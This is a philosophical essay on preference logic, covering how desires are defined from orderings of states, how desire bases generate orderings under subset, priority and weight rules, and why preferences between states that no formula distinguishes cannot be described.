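A defender of orderings can reply that the ranking shows how Alice resolves the conflict. This helps predict which house she buys, but it doesn't explain why she regrets the choice afterwards.

### Wanting the consequences of what one wants

The patient who wanted a filling but no pain posed a problem for goal operators. Dignum and colleagues use much the same example against the principle that agents want whatever they believe will follow from their goals. Suppose the patient is certain that fillings hurt, so only three states are possible. She ranks the painful filling first, then an untreated tooth that doesn't hurt, and last an untreated tooth that does.

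She desires the filling under all four definitions, but she desires pain only under the best-state definition, because the single best state is painful. She does not desire pain in Lorini's sense, since the worst state is painful too. She does not strongly desire it, because an untreated toothache is worse than no pain. She has no ceteris paribus desire for it, since among the states without a filling she prefers the painless one.

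So the familiar objection to goal operators applies to one way of deriving desires from an ordering, not to orderings as such. Dignum and colleagues distinguish desires, which may conflict, from goals, which an agent selects and should be able to achieve together. What is true at the best attainable state looks more like a goal, so best-state desires may still be suitable for modelling goals.

### Adding to what one wants

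If Alice desires C in Lorini's sense, she also desires C ∧ ψ for any ψ. For example, if she desires a cheap house, she also desires a cheap house with a collapsed roof. This follows because every state where C ∧ ψ is true is a state where C is true, and no state where C is true is among the least desirable.

Lorini accepts the inference. On his account, to desire φ is to be attracted to some degree to every situation where φ is true, including those where ψ is also true. He compares this to a reading of permission on which "you may φ" means that every way of doing φ is acceptable. *The Strength of Desires* gives a more general defence. It argues that the logic of desire ought to differ from the logic of belief, because each new belief tends to shrink the set of worlds that might be actual, whereas each new desire tends to enlarge the set of states the agent would find satisfactory.

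This answers part of the objection. If the model includes houses with collapsed roofs and Alice finds a cheap one as bad as anything could be, then she doesn't desire C in Lorini's sense, so the inference never takes her from an acceptable desire to a desire for the worst. The definition is strict, since one such house is enough to cancel her desire for a low price. But it also counts houses with little merit as desired. The house in s7 is expensive and badly built, and its only merit is the neighbourhood, yet Alice desires it because s8 is worse. "Alice finds every such house better than the worst" would be a fairer translation than "Alice wants such a house".

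Strong desire blocks the inference, since Alice strongly desires C and does not strongly desire C ∧ ¬Q. As an alternative, Dubois, Lorini and Prade, in *Nonmonotonic desires*, look for a logic in which adding to a desire can cancel it. They accept that φ and ψ together may satisfy an agent less than either does alone.

### Wanting several things at once

Dignum and colleagues describe a researcher who wants to spend time with his family and wants to finish a paper, but does not want to do both at the same time. None of the four definitions allows exactly this pattern. If both formulas are true at all the best states, so is their conjunction. Lorini's desire for a formula carries over to any conjunction that contains it, and two strong desires imply a strong desire for their conjunction. Doyle and colleagues prove a similar result for ceteris paribus desires when each desired formula is an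 atom, a negated atom or a conjunction of these, and the two formulas share no atoms.

Dignum and colleagues suggest that the problem is how we describe the desires. If the researcher wants to *have spent* time with his family and to *have finished* the paper, he can consistently want both. We can also keep the original descriptions and drop the claim that he wants each thing unconditionally. He wants to write when he isn't with his family, and the ranking represents this conditional desire.

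Wanting two things together also does not imply wanting each one. Someone might prefer a pair of shoes to no shoes, no shoes to a left shoe alone, and a left shoe alone to a right shoe alone. She has a ceteris paribus desire for the pair but not for either individual shoe, because if she lacks one shoe, she would rather not have the other. Doyle and colleagues give an abstract ranking with this pattern to warn designers of planning programs, which often split a goal into parts and pursue them separately.

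Ceteris paribus desires have a clear advantage when someone wants several independent things. Suppose we count φ as a desire whenever every φ-state is at least as good as every ¬φ-state, a weak form of the ∀∀ rule. Doyle and colleagues show that several independent desires then allow only three levels of satisfaction. For example, if Alice desires both C and Q in this way, s4 is at least as good as s5 because s4 has the low price and s5 does not, and s5 is at least as good as s3 because s5 has the quality and s3 does not. Similar comparisons link all the mixed cases, and once we add N as a third desire, the six states from s2 to s7 all tie. Alice could distinguish total success, partial success and total failure, but she could not trade one desire off against another.

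Strong desire is even stricter. If Alice strongly desired both C and Q, s3 would have to be both better and worse than s5. In general, an agent can strongly desire two things only if one of them guarantees the other within the agent's information set.

Lorini's example satisfies this condition. Two autonomous vehicles meet at a crossroads, and each can stop or continue. A vehicle that stops loses time, and if both continue, they collide and both lose time. Each vehicle strongly desires not to lose time and strongly desires not to collide. These desires are compatible because a vehicle that loses no time cannot have collided. Together they rank the outcomes in three levels, from best to worst: losing no time, losing time without colliding, and colliding.

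Ceteris paribus desires for C, Q and N, by contrast, require only that losing merits without gaining any never makes a house better. They leave all other comparisons open.

### Desires that depend on the weather

Doyle and colleagues also give the example of someone deciding whether to wear a raincoat. She would rather it didn't rain. If it rains, she prefers to wear the coat, and if it doesn't, she prefers to go without. Her ranking from best to worst is therefore no rain without a coat, no rain with a coat, rain with a coat, and rain without a coat.

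She has a best-state desire to go without the coat. In Lorini's sense she desires to wear it, because the worst state is the one where she gets wet. She has no ceteris paribus desire either way, but she has one for the coat if we keep only the rainy states. The first two definitions reflect different attitudes to risk. Best-state desire suits someone who expects things to turn out well, while Lorini proves that, as long as there is a least desirable state, desire for φ in his sense is the same as a pessimistic preference for φ over ¬φ.

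What she should do depends on the forecast, which is not part of her preferences. Qualitative decision theory starts from this observation and tries to do what decision theory does without numerical probabilities and utilities. Boutilier's *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* combines statements about what the agent prefers with statements about what is normally the case, adds a simple model of action, and derives goals from these. For example, if it normally rains, the goal should be to wear the coat. Boutilier's *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (1994) develops the system for settings in which the agent may have to withdraw a conclusion when it learns more.

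Lorini's "realistic" preferences use a similar idea. They compare formulas only at the states the agent finds most plausible, so a person who expects rain realistically prefers the coat, whether she is an optimist or a pessimist. Expecting rain doesn't change her desires, because Lorini keeps the rankings of states by plausibility and by desirability independent. He notes that dropping this assumption could model wishful thinking. The most plausible states would then all have to be among the best or all among the worst, and an agent would believe whatever it strongly desired unless it believed the opposite.

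### The case for orderings

A ranking of states settles trade-offs that a list of desires leaves open. Of the 40,320 rankings without ties, the 5,040 that put s1 first all give Alice the same best-state desires. In 48 of the rankings, C, Q and N are all ceteris paribus desires. Knowing these three desires isn't enough to tell whether she would take the house in s4 or the one in s5, but her ranking determines which. This is the strongest reason to start with an ordering, because the difficulties with particular definitions of desire are mostly difficulties in summarising it. If a summary is misleading about raincoats or shoes, we can still check how the states are ranked.

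Starting with an ordering also connects desire with decision theory and game theory. If a ranking of states is finite and complete, one can give better states higher numbers and treat the numbers as utilities. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can do better by changing only their own action. Van Benthem and colleagues define it with an operator for "at least as good", in a language that also has a name for the situation and an operator for holding the other players' actions fixed. The crossroads example has two equilibria, and in each, one vehicle stops while the other continues.

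Suppose Alice can have the house in s4 for certain or toss a coin between the houses in s1 and s8. Her ranking puts s4 between the other two but doesn't determine which offer she should accept. Expected utility would determine it, but only with numbers that measure how much better one house is than another. Qualitative theories use simpler rules. Under the maxmin rule she compares the worst possible result of each offer and takes s4, and under the maxmax rule she compares the best and tosses the coin.

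An agent can have an ordering without being able to state it. A dog that chooses the sofa over the rug and the rug over the kitchen floor has preferences among the three, but no formulas for what it likes about them. The same may be true of Alice if she reliably prefers some houses to others and cannot explain why. A desire base for either of them would have to describe their preferences in someone else's vocabulary.

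The modeller still needs a vocabulary. Doyle and Wellman (1994) point out in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* that expressing a general pattern of preference requires a language that can refer to classes of outcomes. For ceteris paribus desires, the choice of vocabulary can change the result. Suppose the modeller replaces the atom Q with an atom M, which means that quality and neighbourhood are both good or both bad. The eight states, Alice's ranking and the results of the other three definitions stay the same. But "other things being equal" now means equal in price and in M. Among affordable houses where M is false, Alice prefers s2, in the bad neighbourhood, to s3, in the good one, so she no longer has a ceteris paribus desire for a good neighbourhood.

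## How a list of formulas produces an ordering

The ordering of states that a desire base yields under a rule of comparison is its generated ordering under that rule. Three rules matter here:

- Under the subset rule, u ≼ v if every formula in the base that is true at u is also true at v.
- Under the priority rule, some formulas are more important than others, and a gain on one can make up for a loss on a less important one. So u ≼ v if, for every formula in the base that is true at u and false at v, some more important formula is false at u and true at v.
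- Under the weights rule, every formula has a number, and u ≼ v if the numbers of the formulas true at v add up to at least as much as those of the formulas true at u.

*Normal Forms for Priority Graphs* (van Benthem and Grossi 2011) defines both the subset rule and the priority rule. It allows gaps in the order of importance, so two formulas may be neither ranked one above the other nor equally important. A desire base with an order of importance is called a priority base, and one with gaps is also called a priority graph. If no formula is more important than any other, satisfying one can't make up for failing to satisfy another, so the priority rule gives the same ordering as the subset rule.

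### Alice's houses under the three rules

Suppose Alice's base is {C, Q, N}. Under the subset rule, one house is at least as good as another if it has all the other's merits. This settles 19 of the 28 pairs of houses. In the other nine, each house has a merit that the other lacks, so the two are incomparable.

The priority rule settles all 28 pairs if C is more important than Q and Q is more important than N. It then works like alphabetical order and gives the familiar ranking from s8 up to s1. This ranking agrees with the subset rule on the 19 pairs that rule settles, because a house with all of another's merits is no worse on any formula.

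Weights also make every pair of houses comparable, although two houses may tie. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 for C, Q and N give totals from 0 for s8 to 7 for s1, and produce the same ranking again. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, quality and neighbourhood together outweigh price, so the ranking changes, and a house that satisfies only Q and N now ranks above one that satisfies only C.

| Houses | Subset rule | Priority rule (C, Q, N) | Weights 3, 2, 2 |
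|---|---|---|---|
| s3 and s4 | s3 better | s3 better | s3 better (5 to 3) |
| s2 and s3 | incomparable | s2 better | equally good (5 each) |
| s4 and s5 | incomparable | s4 better | s5 better (4 to 3) |
| s6 and s7 | incomparable | s6 better | equally good (2 each) |

We saw earlier that C, Q and N are all ceteris paribus desires in 48 of the rankings without ties. These are the rankings that agree with the subset rule on all 19 pairs. Six of them come from the priority rule, one for each order of importance. Twelve come from weights, because each of the six orders of the weights gives two rankings, depending on whether the heaviest atom outweighs the other two together.

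The other 36 rankings need compound formulas. Suppose Alice cares more about quality than neighbourhood in a house beyond her budget, where she won't stay long, but more about neighbourhood in a house she can afford. Neither fixed weights for Q and N nor an order of importance among C, Q and N can produce both preferences.

A single formula ranks the states by putting those where it is true above those where it is false, so we can think of each rule as a way of combining several two-level rankings. Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens (2002) study preference relations in general in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*. They show that the lexicographic rule, which is the priority rule applied to relations, is the only one that satisfies conditions similar to those the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for combining voters' rankings. I don't think this counts against weights here,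 because adding up weights also gives a good ordering when every ranking to be combined has only two levels.

### Conflict and indifference

An empty base makes all states equally good under the subset rule, because it contains no formula on which two states could differ. Adding a formula φ removes u ≼ v whenever φ is true at u and false at v, and never adds a comparison.

Now suppose Alice has the conflicting base {C, ¬C}. Every affordable house satisfies only C, and every other house satisfies only ¬C. Under the subset rule, any two affordable houses are therefore equally good, even in different neighbourhoods, because Alice has no desire about the neighbourhood. Any affordable house is incomparable with any unaffordable one, so she cannot rank houses by price, because her two desires about it conflict.

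Even with N added to the base, an affordable house in a good neighbourhood is still incomparable with an unaffordable house in a bad one. If the agent were indifferent about price, the house in the good neighbourhood would rank higher.

The other rules treat {C, ¬C} differently. If C is more important than ¬C, the priority rule ranks every affordable house above every unaffordable one, and ¬C has no effect. Under the weight rule, all the houses tie if C and ¬C have equal weights; otherwise, the houses that satisfy the formula with the greater weight rank higher. Because any two totals are comparable, weights cannot represent Alice as torn, and a modeller who thinks she is torn should use another rule.

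Combining two bases can also create conflicts. In *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, van Benthem, Grossi and Liu use priority bases for obligations and imagine two legal codes that forbid murder. One requires a murderer at least to kill gently, and the other at least to kill quickly. If m means that there is a murder, g that it is gentle and q that it is quick, the combined base is {¬m, m → g, m → q}. States without a murder satisfy all three formulas and are best. A murder that is neither gentle nor quick satisfies none of them and is worst. If no murder can be both, gentle murders and quick murders are incomparable. In general, the subset rule gives u ≼ v for two bases combined exactly when it gives u ≼ v for each of them separately.

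Another cause of gaps in an ordering is that an agent cannot compare the importance of two desires. De Jongh and Liu (2006), in *Optimality, Belief and Preference*, also use Alice's search for a house. They borrow the ranked list from optimality theory in linguistics, where ranked constraints select the best of several candidate utterances. In one variation, Alice also wants convenient transport and cannot compare its importance with that of the neighbourhood. If two houses tie on price and quality, but one has the better neighbourhood and the other the better transport, she cannot rank them.

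Ignorance can also leave gaps in the ordering. Suppose three buyers share the list C, Q, N and know that house d1 is affordable, but have heard nothing about the price of house d2. Alice prefers d1 because she believes that it is affordable and has no such belief about d2. Bob has no preference until he knows the price of d2. Carol has no preference yet either, but she considers what the price could be. If she learns that d1 is well built and d2 is not, she prefers d1, since it would then be the better house whatever d2 costs. Alice's method always produces a complete ordering, but Bob's and Carol's can leave gaps. Learning the price of d2 might close Bob's gap, but it would not help someone who wants both C and ¬C.

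### Trading importance for longer formulas

Alice's ranking from s8 up to s1 comes from C, Q and N under the priority rule. It also comes from the following seven formulas under the subset rule, with no order of importance:

C ∧ Q ∧ N, C ∧ Q, C ∧ (Q ∨ N), C, C ∨ (Q ∧ N), C ∨ Q, C ∨ Q ∨ N

The formula C ∧ Q ∧ N is true only at s1, C ∧ Q at s1 and s2, C ∧ (Q ∨ N) at s1 to s3, and so on up to C ∨ Q ∨ N, which is true everywhere except s8. Each house therefore satisfies every formula on the list that a worse house satisfies, and at least one more.

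Van Benthem and Grossi claim that such a translation is always possible, so the subset rule can generate any ordering that the priority rule can, using some other base. The claim is right, but their construction fails for some priority graphs. Suppose a buyer cares more about a short commute than about parking, and more about a garden than about a balcony, and can make no other comparisons of importance. One house has parking and a balcony, and a second has a short commute and a garden. By the priority rule the second house is better, because the commute makes up for the parking and the garden makes up for the balcony. The construction requires a single gain that is more important than every loss. There isn't one, so it leaves the houses incomparable.

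We can repair this by listing every possible combination of truth values for the formulas in the priority base and comparing the combinations using the priority rule. For each combination, the new base contains a formula that is true at exactly the states whose combination is at least as good as that one. If the original base is finite, there are finitely many combinations, so we can always write the new base down, although it may be much longer.

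In their work on obligation, van Benthem and colleagues build the nesting into the definition. They allow one formula to rank above another only if the states where it is true are some, but not all, of the states where the other is true. Alice's seven formulas satisfy this condition, but C, Q and N do not, since there are affordable houses of poor quality and well-built houses beyond her budget. "Priority graph" means different things in papers by some of the same authors. *Normal Forms for Priority Graphs* allows any finite set of formulas with any strict partial order on it. Under the narrower definition, whether a set of formulas qualifies also depends on the model, which determines where the formulas are true.

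With a nested list, we can find what is best in given circumstances by going down it to the first formula that is still possible. If Alice learns that every house on the market is beyond her budget, the first four of her seven formulas are impossible. The fifth is C ∨ (Q ∧ N), which now amounts to Q ∧ N, so she should look for a well-built house in a good neighbourhood. Van Benthem and colleagues prove that what follows from the first possible formula and the circumstances is exactly what is true at the best remaining states, so the list gives the same answer as the ordering.

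### A base for every ordering

With compound formulas we can generate every ordering of Alice's eight states, including those with ties or gaps. The exact claim is as follows.

Suppose the language has finitely many atoms and no two states in the model agree on all of them. Then every reflexive and transitive relation ≼ on the states is generated by some desire base under the subset rule.

The proof constructs the base.

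1. With n atoms there are at most 2ⁿ states. For each state w, let name(w) be the conjunction of all the atoms true at w and the negations of all the atoms false at w. For example, name(s3) is C ∧ ¬Q ∧ N. This formula is true at w and nowhere else, because every other state differs from w on at least one atom.
2. For each state w, let up(w) be the disjunction of name(v) for all states v with w ≼ v. So up(w) is true at exactly the states that are at least as good as w. The base contains up(w) for every state w.
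3. Suppose u ≼ v. If up(w) is true at u, then w ≼ u. By transitivity w ≼ v, so up(w) is true at v. Every formula in the base that is true at u is therefore true at v, as the subset rule requires.
4. Conversely, suppose every formula in the base that is true at u is also true at v. By reflexivity u ≼ u, so up(u) is true at u. It is therefore true at v as well, which means that u ≼ v.

The idea behind the proof predates its use in preference logic. Van Benthem and Grossi relate their construction to a textbook result in order theory, that each element of an ordering can be represented by the set of elements at or above it.

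The ordering must be transitive and reflexive, because the subset rule generates only relations that are both. It need not be complete. The first step requires both conditions on the language, because with infinitely many atoms, name(w) could be infinitely long, and if another state agreed with w on every atom, name(w) would be true at that state too.

In a smaller version of Alice's problem, only price and neighbourhood matter, so there are four states. An affordable house in a good neighbourhood (w1) is best. The two states in which the house is beyond her budget (w3 and w4) are equally good, because she would soon have to leave and so doesn't care about the neighbourhood. But she cannot say whether either is better or worse than an affordable house in a bad neighbourhood (w2), where she would be stuck.

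| State | What is true there | States at least as good | Formula up(w), simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | C, N | w1 | C ∧ N |
| w2 | C, ¬N | w1, w2 | C |
| w3 | ¬C, N | w1, w3, w4 | C → N |
| w4 | ¬C, ¬N | w1, w3, w4 | C → N |

The base is {C ∧ N, C, C → N}. At w1 all three formulas are true. At w2 only C is true, and at w3 and w4 only C → N is true. The subset rule therefore ranks w1 highest, ranks w3 and w4 equally, and leaves w2 incomparable with both, as required.

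We can drop C ∧ N from the base without changing the ordering, because a state satisfies it exactly when it satisfies the other two formulas. The construction works for every ordering, though the base it produces may not be the shortest or the only one. All 355 reflexive and transitive relations on four states are therefore describable in this sense, as are the more than 640 million on eight.

### What different versions assume

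Published versions of this result differ in their assumptions, most importantly in whether the modeller may choose the vocabulary after seeing the ordering.

De Jongh and Liu can add new properties to the language. They compare objects, such as houses, and prove that reflexivity, transitivity and completeness are the only general principles that hold for every preference derived from a ranked list. To do this, they have to show that any complete ordering of finitely many objects comes from some list. If the objects from best to worst are d1, d2, d3 and so on, they introduce a property P1 that only d1 has, a property P2 that only d2 has, and so on, and rank the properties in the same order. (Objects that tie can share a property.) The theorem above is more demanding because the objects must be distinguished using only the atoms already in the language.

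Liu's later paper *A Two-Level Perspective on Preference* (2011) extends and reinterprets earlier theorems of this kind. Computer scientists have used her work on priority graphs to connect logics of desire with programs. In *Tractable reasoning about Agent Programming in Dynamic Preference Logic*, Souza, Moreira and Vieira (2019) describe an agent program that stores finite sets of formulas for what the agent knows, believes and desires, and for the plans it has adopted. Each desire is numbered, and lower numbers mean greater importance. Citing Liu, they state in Proposition 16 that if every state in a model is a set of atoms, some program generates the model, including its ordering of states by desirability.

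Because states are sets of atoms, no two states agree on every atom. The proposition also needs the set of atoms to be finite, since a finite program can mention only finitely many of them, and the ordering to be complete. Souza and colleagues treat all the desires with the same number as a single conjunction, so a state gets credit for them only if it satisfies them all. The most important number at which two states differ determines their order, and if they differ at none, they tie. So no program can generate a model with one atom C and two incomparable states, although their definition of a model allows it. If Alice gives C and ¬C the same number, all houses tie at that number because none satisfies both, so her conflict is represented as indifference.

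Counting the formulas at each number separately would solve this problem. If all the desires had the same number, this rule would be the subset rule, and the theorem above would apply. With finitely many atoms, Proposition 16 would hold for incomplete orderings too.

### Whether the base gives the agent's reasons

Priority bases are attractive partly because they seem to explain preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "two-layer structure" for models that represent both a preference and the reasons for it. In a priority model, one layer is the formulas, ranked by importance, and the other is the ordering of states. De Jongh and Liu wanted to present the ordering together with the reasons behind it. Van Benthem and Liu's *Deontic Logic and Changing Preferences* presents its logics in two versions, one starting with a relation of betterness between worlds and the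 other with explicit priority graphs.

If Alice chooses houses by checking C, then Q, then N, her priority base explains her ordering. The theorem doesn't show that every ordering has an explanation like this. Its proof constructs a base from the ordering, so it would give us one even if Alice had ranked the eight houses by drawing lots. If s6 came out first and s3 second, the base would contain the formula (¬C ∧ Q ∧ ¬N) ∨ (C ∧ ¬Q ∧ N). This formula is true at just those two states, and nobody would offer it as a reason for liking a house.

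A short and natural base may not give her reasons either. In the four-state example, {C, C → N} looks like a sensible pair of wishes. Alice wants an affordable house, and if the house is affordable, she wants a good neighbourhood. But C → N is also true of every house she can't afford, because C is false there. Under the subset rule this counts in favour of those houses, and it is why w3 is not worse than w2. Alice would probably give a different reason, perhaps that she dreads being stuck in a bad neighbourhood and an expensive house would at least spare her that.

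Choosing a different base doesn't avoid the problem. If a base generates this ordering under the subset rule, any of its formulas that is true at one state must also be true at every state at least as good. To prevent w3 ≼ w2, one of the formulas must be true at w3 and false at w2. The only set of states that meets both conditions is w1, w3 and w4, so every such base contains C → N or something equivalent to it. If C → N isn't one of Alice's reasons, any base that generates her ordering this way includes something that isn't one of her reasons.

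In their work on reasons in rational choice, Dietrich and List start from the idea that an agent's preferences depend on certain properties of the alternatives. This goes beyond claiming that a base exists, because it is about why people prefer what they do. Even a preference that is purely a matter of taste has a base if the two conditions hold. So to find out whether a formula is one of Alice's reasons, we need evidence beyond her ordering, such as what she considers when she chooses, or how her preferences would change if she stopped caring about the price.

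## Preferences between states that no formula tells apart

Every ordering of Alice's eight kinds of house has a desire base because any two kinds differ on some atom. Suppose she now views two houses, a and b, that are both affordable, well built and in a good neighbourhood. The language's only atoms are still C, Q and N, so all three are true at both states. Alice strictly prefers b because of how the light falls in its kitchen.

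The two states are indistinguishable, meaning that they satisfy exactly the same formulas of the language. Cases like this are the basis of an argument that some preferences have no description:

1. In a syntactic treatment, the ranking of two states depends only on which formulas of the language are true at each.
2. States that satisfy the same formulas therefore rank equally.
3. An agent can strictly prefer one such state to another.
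4. So some preferences have no description in that language.

Souza and Moreira (2019), in *Bringing Belief Base Change into Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, show that some preference orderings can't be generated by any priority graph. In their example, the same atoms are true in two worlds, but one world is strictly better. No propositional formula distinguishes the two, so no priority graph generates the ordering. They go on to exclude models of this kind, and they don't argue that any agent has such a preference, so that claim needs separate support.

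In *Language-based Games*, utilities depend on formulas by definition, because players assign utilities to situations defined as maximal consistent sets of formulas. Each set is a complete description in the chosen language, since adding any other formula would make it inconsistent. Houses a and b have the same complete description in Alice's language, so they would have the same utility.

### Why indistinguishable states tie

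Two states that agree on every atom also agree on every formula built from the atoms. If states a and b agree on φ, they agree on ¬φ, which is true exactly where φ is not. If they agree on φ and on ψ, they agree on φ ∧ ψ. Every formula is built from the atoms by applying negation and conjunction finitely many times.

Now take any desire base in the language. All three rules of comparison make a and b equally good:

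- Under the subset rule, every formula in the base that is true at a is also true at b, so a ≼ b. The same holds in the other direction, so b ≼ a.
- Under the priority rule, a formula true at a and false at b would need a more important one to make up for it. There are no such formulas, so a ≼ b, and likewise b ≼ a.
- Under the weights rule, the same numbers go into both totals, so the totals are equal.

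The result holds for any other rule that depends only on which formulas are true. Under such a rule, a compares with b exactly as it compares with itself, and every state is at least as good as itself. So of the four possible preference relations between a and b (a is better, b is better, they tie, or they are incomparable), a desire base can generate only the tie.

By transitivity, a and b also compare the same way with any third state. If some house is at least as good as a, and a is at least as good as b, then that house is at least as good as b. *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020) has a close parallel in default reasoning. There, the base is a set of conditionals of the form "if A, then usually B", and a world falsifies a conditional if A is true there and B is false. By the paper's first lemma, two worlds that falsify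 the same conditionals stand in the same relation to every other world.

The smallest model with an indescribable preference has two states, a and b, where a ≺ b and the same atoms are true at both. One state is not enough, because no state is strictly better than itself.

When there are finitely many atoms, the describable orderings are exactly those in which all indistinguishable states tie. We have just seen that a desire base generates only orderings of this kind. Conversely, if indistinguishable states tie, the earlier construction still works. The formula up(w), true at exactly the states at least as good as w, can't separate a state from its duplicates, but this separation isn't needed because the duplicates are equally good.

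Even one duplicate state makes most orderings indescribable. The smaller version of Alice's problem has four states that differ in price or neighbourhood. If we add a second copy of one of them, the five states have 6,942 reflexive and transitive orderings, of which only 355 are describable.

### Claret and hock

Von Wright called a preference extrinsic if it rests on a reason and intrinsic if it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a person who prefers claret, a red wine, to hock, a white one. Her preference is extrinsic if she prefers claret because it is good for her health, and intrinsic if she just likes the taste better.

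A preference can be intrinsic and still have a description. If K means that the glass contains claret, the base {K} ranks claret above hock. A person can have this base whether she prefers claret for her health, because she likes it, or for no reason at all.

Suppose instead that she does have a reason but no words for it. She likes claret for its slight roughness on the tongue, which she has never learned to call "tannic". Then she can't explain her preference, but she can still state it, and {K} still generates it.

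The difficulty arises when both glasses contain claret and she prefers the one on the right. K is then true of both. If K is the only atom, no desire base generates her preference, because no formula of the language is true of one glass and false of the other. This holds even if she can state an excellent reason for her preference, for example that her doctor told her the wine on the right contains less alcohol.

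### Whether anyone has such a preference

If K is the only atom in the language, it is easy to find people who prefer one of two glasses that no formula tells apart. The interesting question is whether an agent can have such a preference in her own language, which has all her words for wine.

Suppose we pour two clarets for her on twenty occasions, changing their positions at random, and she picks the same wine every time. Someone guessing would do this about once in half a million attempts. Before each choice we ask her to describe both wines, and she gives them the same description. The natural conclusion is that she tastes a difference she has no word for and prefers one wine because of it. Similarly, someone may find one of two faces kinder, although everything she would say about it also fits the other.

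One can object that she would find a word if pressed, perhaps calling the wine on the right "rounder". But a word she finds only after choosing may have had nothing to do with the choice. Osherson and Weinstein (2011) remark in *Preference based on reasons* that the reasons that come to mind are not always the ones that govern choice, and that how people combine reasons seems largely hidden from introspection. To show that "rounder" was in her language all along, we would have to find that she applies it consistently to other wines.

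We can test whether an agent has preferences that her words can't describe by counting, without relying on what she says about her choices. An agent with n yes/no words has at most 2ⁿ complete descriptions, so three words for faces give her at most eight. If she consistently ranks nine faces without ties, at least two of them share a description, and she prefers one of those two to the other. The test is of little use in practice, because thirty independent words give more than a billion descriptions and nobody ranks that many faces.

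Being able to tell two things apart is different from being able to describe the difference. The wine drinker perceives a difference but has no word for it. A collector may want an original painting rather than a forgery, even if she could never tell them apart. A desire base can represent her preference because she has a word for the difference ("original").

Some agents may have no preferences beyond what their language can describe. *Language-based Games* pays special attention to languages that can express only coarse beliefs. For example, a player might classify events only as likely or unlikely because they don't care whether a likely event has a probability of 0.81 or 0.82. The argument requires only that some agents do have preferences their language can't describe, and the wine drinker seems to be a clear case.

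### Properties that have no word

Theories that base preferences on reasons might seem to rule out Alice's preference for b. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, describe an agent who attends to only some properties of her options, which they call motivationally salient. The agent compares two options by how a "weighing relation" ranks the combinations of salient properties they have.

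In their example, an agent chooses among four cakes: one sweet and healthy, one only healthy, one only sweet, and one neither. When both properties are salient, she ranks the cakes in that order, from best to worst. When only sweetness is salient, the two sweet cakes tie. When neither property is salient, all four tie. Her weighing relation is the same in all three cases.

Dietrich and List assume as an axiom that the agent is indifferent between any two options with the same salient properties. They regard this as a reasonable constraint, and it is hard to deny, because if nothing that matters to Alice distinguishes a from b, she seems to have no reason to prefer b.

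The reply is that the light in the kitchen does distinguish the states. The axiom is about properties and the argument is about formulas of a language, so they conflict only if we also assume that every property that affects Alice's preferences corresponds to a formula.

Dietrich and List do not assume this. They consider two ways to define a property. The first identifies it with the set of options that have it, so the set containing only b is a property even if no formula picks it out. The second defines it by a description or label, so two different properties may apply to exactly the same options. For example, the election candidates who are at least 50 years old might be the same people as those with at least 25 years of political experience. Dietrich and List adopt the second approach, though their theorems hold on both.

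Even if a label is a word, it need not be one of the agent's words and may be only the theorist's. Dietrich and List allow the agent to focus on a property without being conscious of doing so, and they say that she need not have direct cognitive access to the weighing relation.

This reply makes the axiom very easy to satisfy. If being house b counts as a property that can motivate Alice, any ordering of the houses is compatible with the axiom. To explain her choice, we need an independent account of which properties motivate her. Dietrich and List recognise this need and show how assumptions about the salient properties can make their theory testable. For instance, if at most three properties are ever salient, the agent's ordering can have no more than eight levels.

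Osherson and Weinstein represent reasons as scales that assign a number to each world, not as formulas or properties. When someone considers installing a fire alarm, one scale might measure safety, another cost, and a third might take both into account. Alice could have a scale for light that assigns 3 to house a and 7 to house b. The theory allows two worlds to have different numbers even if the same atoms are true in both.

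Osherson and Weinstein consider the natural source of that requirement, but only as an optional condition. They call a model "extensional" if no two worlds agree on every atom, and "discernible" if no two worlds agree on every scale. Alice's model is discernible but not extensional, so she has a reason to prefer b even though no formula built from the atoms distinguishes the houses.

Their richer language doesn't help if a and b are the only worlds. It has formulas that compare φ with ψ on a given scale. Such a formula is true if the world the agent imagines when she supposes φ scores at least as high as the one she imagines when she supposes ψ. Suppose that φ and ψ are each true at both worlds or at neither. If either is true at neither world, the comparison is false by definition, wherever Alice is. If both are true at both worlds, she imagines the same world for each, so the comparison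 is true. In both cases, the comparison has the same truth value at a and b. Since this covers every way of building a formula, no formula in the language separates a from b, although one house scores more than twice as high as the other.

### Adding an atom

The obvious remedy is to add an atom L, meaning that the kitchen is light. L is true at b and false at a, so the base {L} ranks b above a. The modeller may well have been wrong to leave L out.

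Fenrong Liu's representation theorem, as *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (2019) presents it, shows that any reflexive and transitive ordering can be generated by some priority graph, given a suitable assignment of atoms to states. This result relies on our freedom to choose the assignment after seeing the ordering. Souza and Moreira's example of two worlds shows that the theorem fails if the assignment is fixed beforehand.

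Adding L to the language makes it possible to write a desire base that generates Alice's preference, but there is still no such base in C, Q and N alone. The larger language is limited too, because its four atoms can distinguish at most sixteen houses. Among seventeen houses, at least two must have the same description, and Alice might prefer one of those to the other. So although every finite ordering can be described in some language, no language with finitely many atoms can describe them all.

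Whether the new atom helps us predict Alice's other preferences also depends on what it means. If L means that the kitchen is light, we can check whether it is true of a house that Alice hasn't seen, and predict that she will like the house better if it is. If we introduce L only as the atom that is true at b, it generates the right ordering of the two houses, but we can't use it to predict what she will think of another house.

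### "No state is better than this one"

The language of preference models provides another way to distinguish the two houses. In this language, ⟨≺⟩⊤ means that some state is better than the current one, so ¬⟨≺⟩⊤ means that none is. In the two-state model, ¬⟨≺⟩⊤ is true at b and false at a, and it requires no new atoms. We could therefore try using {¬⟨≺⟩⊤} as Alice's desire base.

We can't work out where this formula is true until we have the ordering, but the base was supposed to give us the ordering. We could try to avoid this circularity by assuming an ordering, finding where the formula is true, and checking whether the base generates the ordering we assumed. The table shows the results for all four orderings of a and b, using the subset rule.

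| Ordering assumed | Where ¬⟨≺⟩⊤ is true | Ordering generated |
|---|---|---|
| b better than a | b | b better than a |
| a better than b | a | a better than b |
| tie | a and b | tie |
| incomparable | a and b | tie |

Three of the four orderings reproduce themselves. Someone who had only the base couldn't tell whether Alice prefers b, prefers a or is indifferent.

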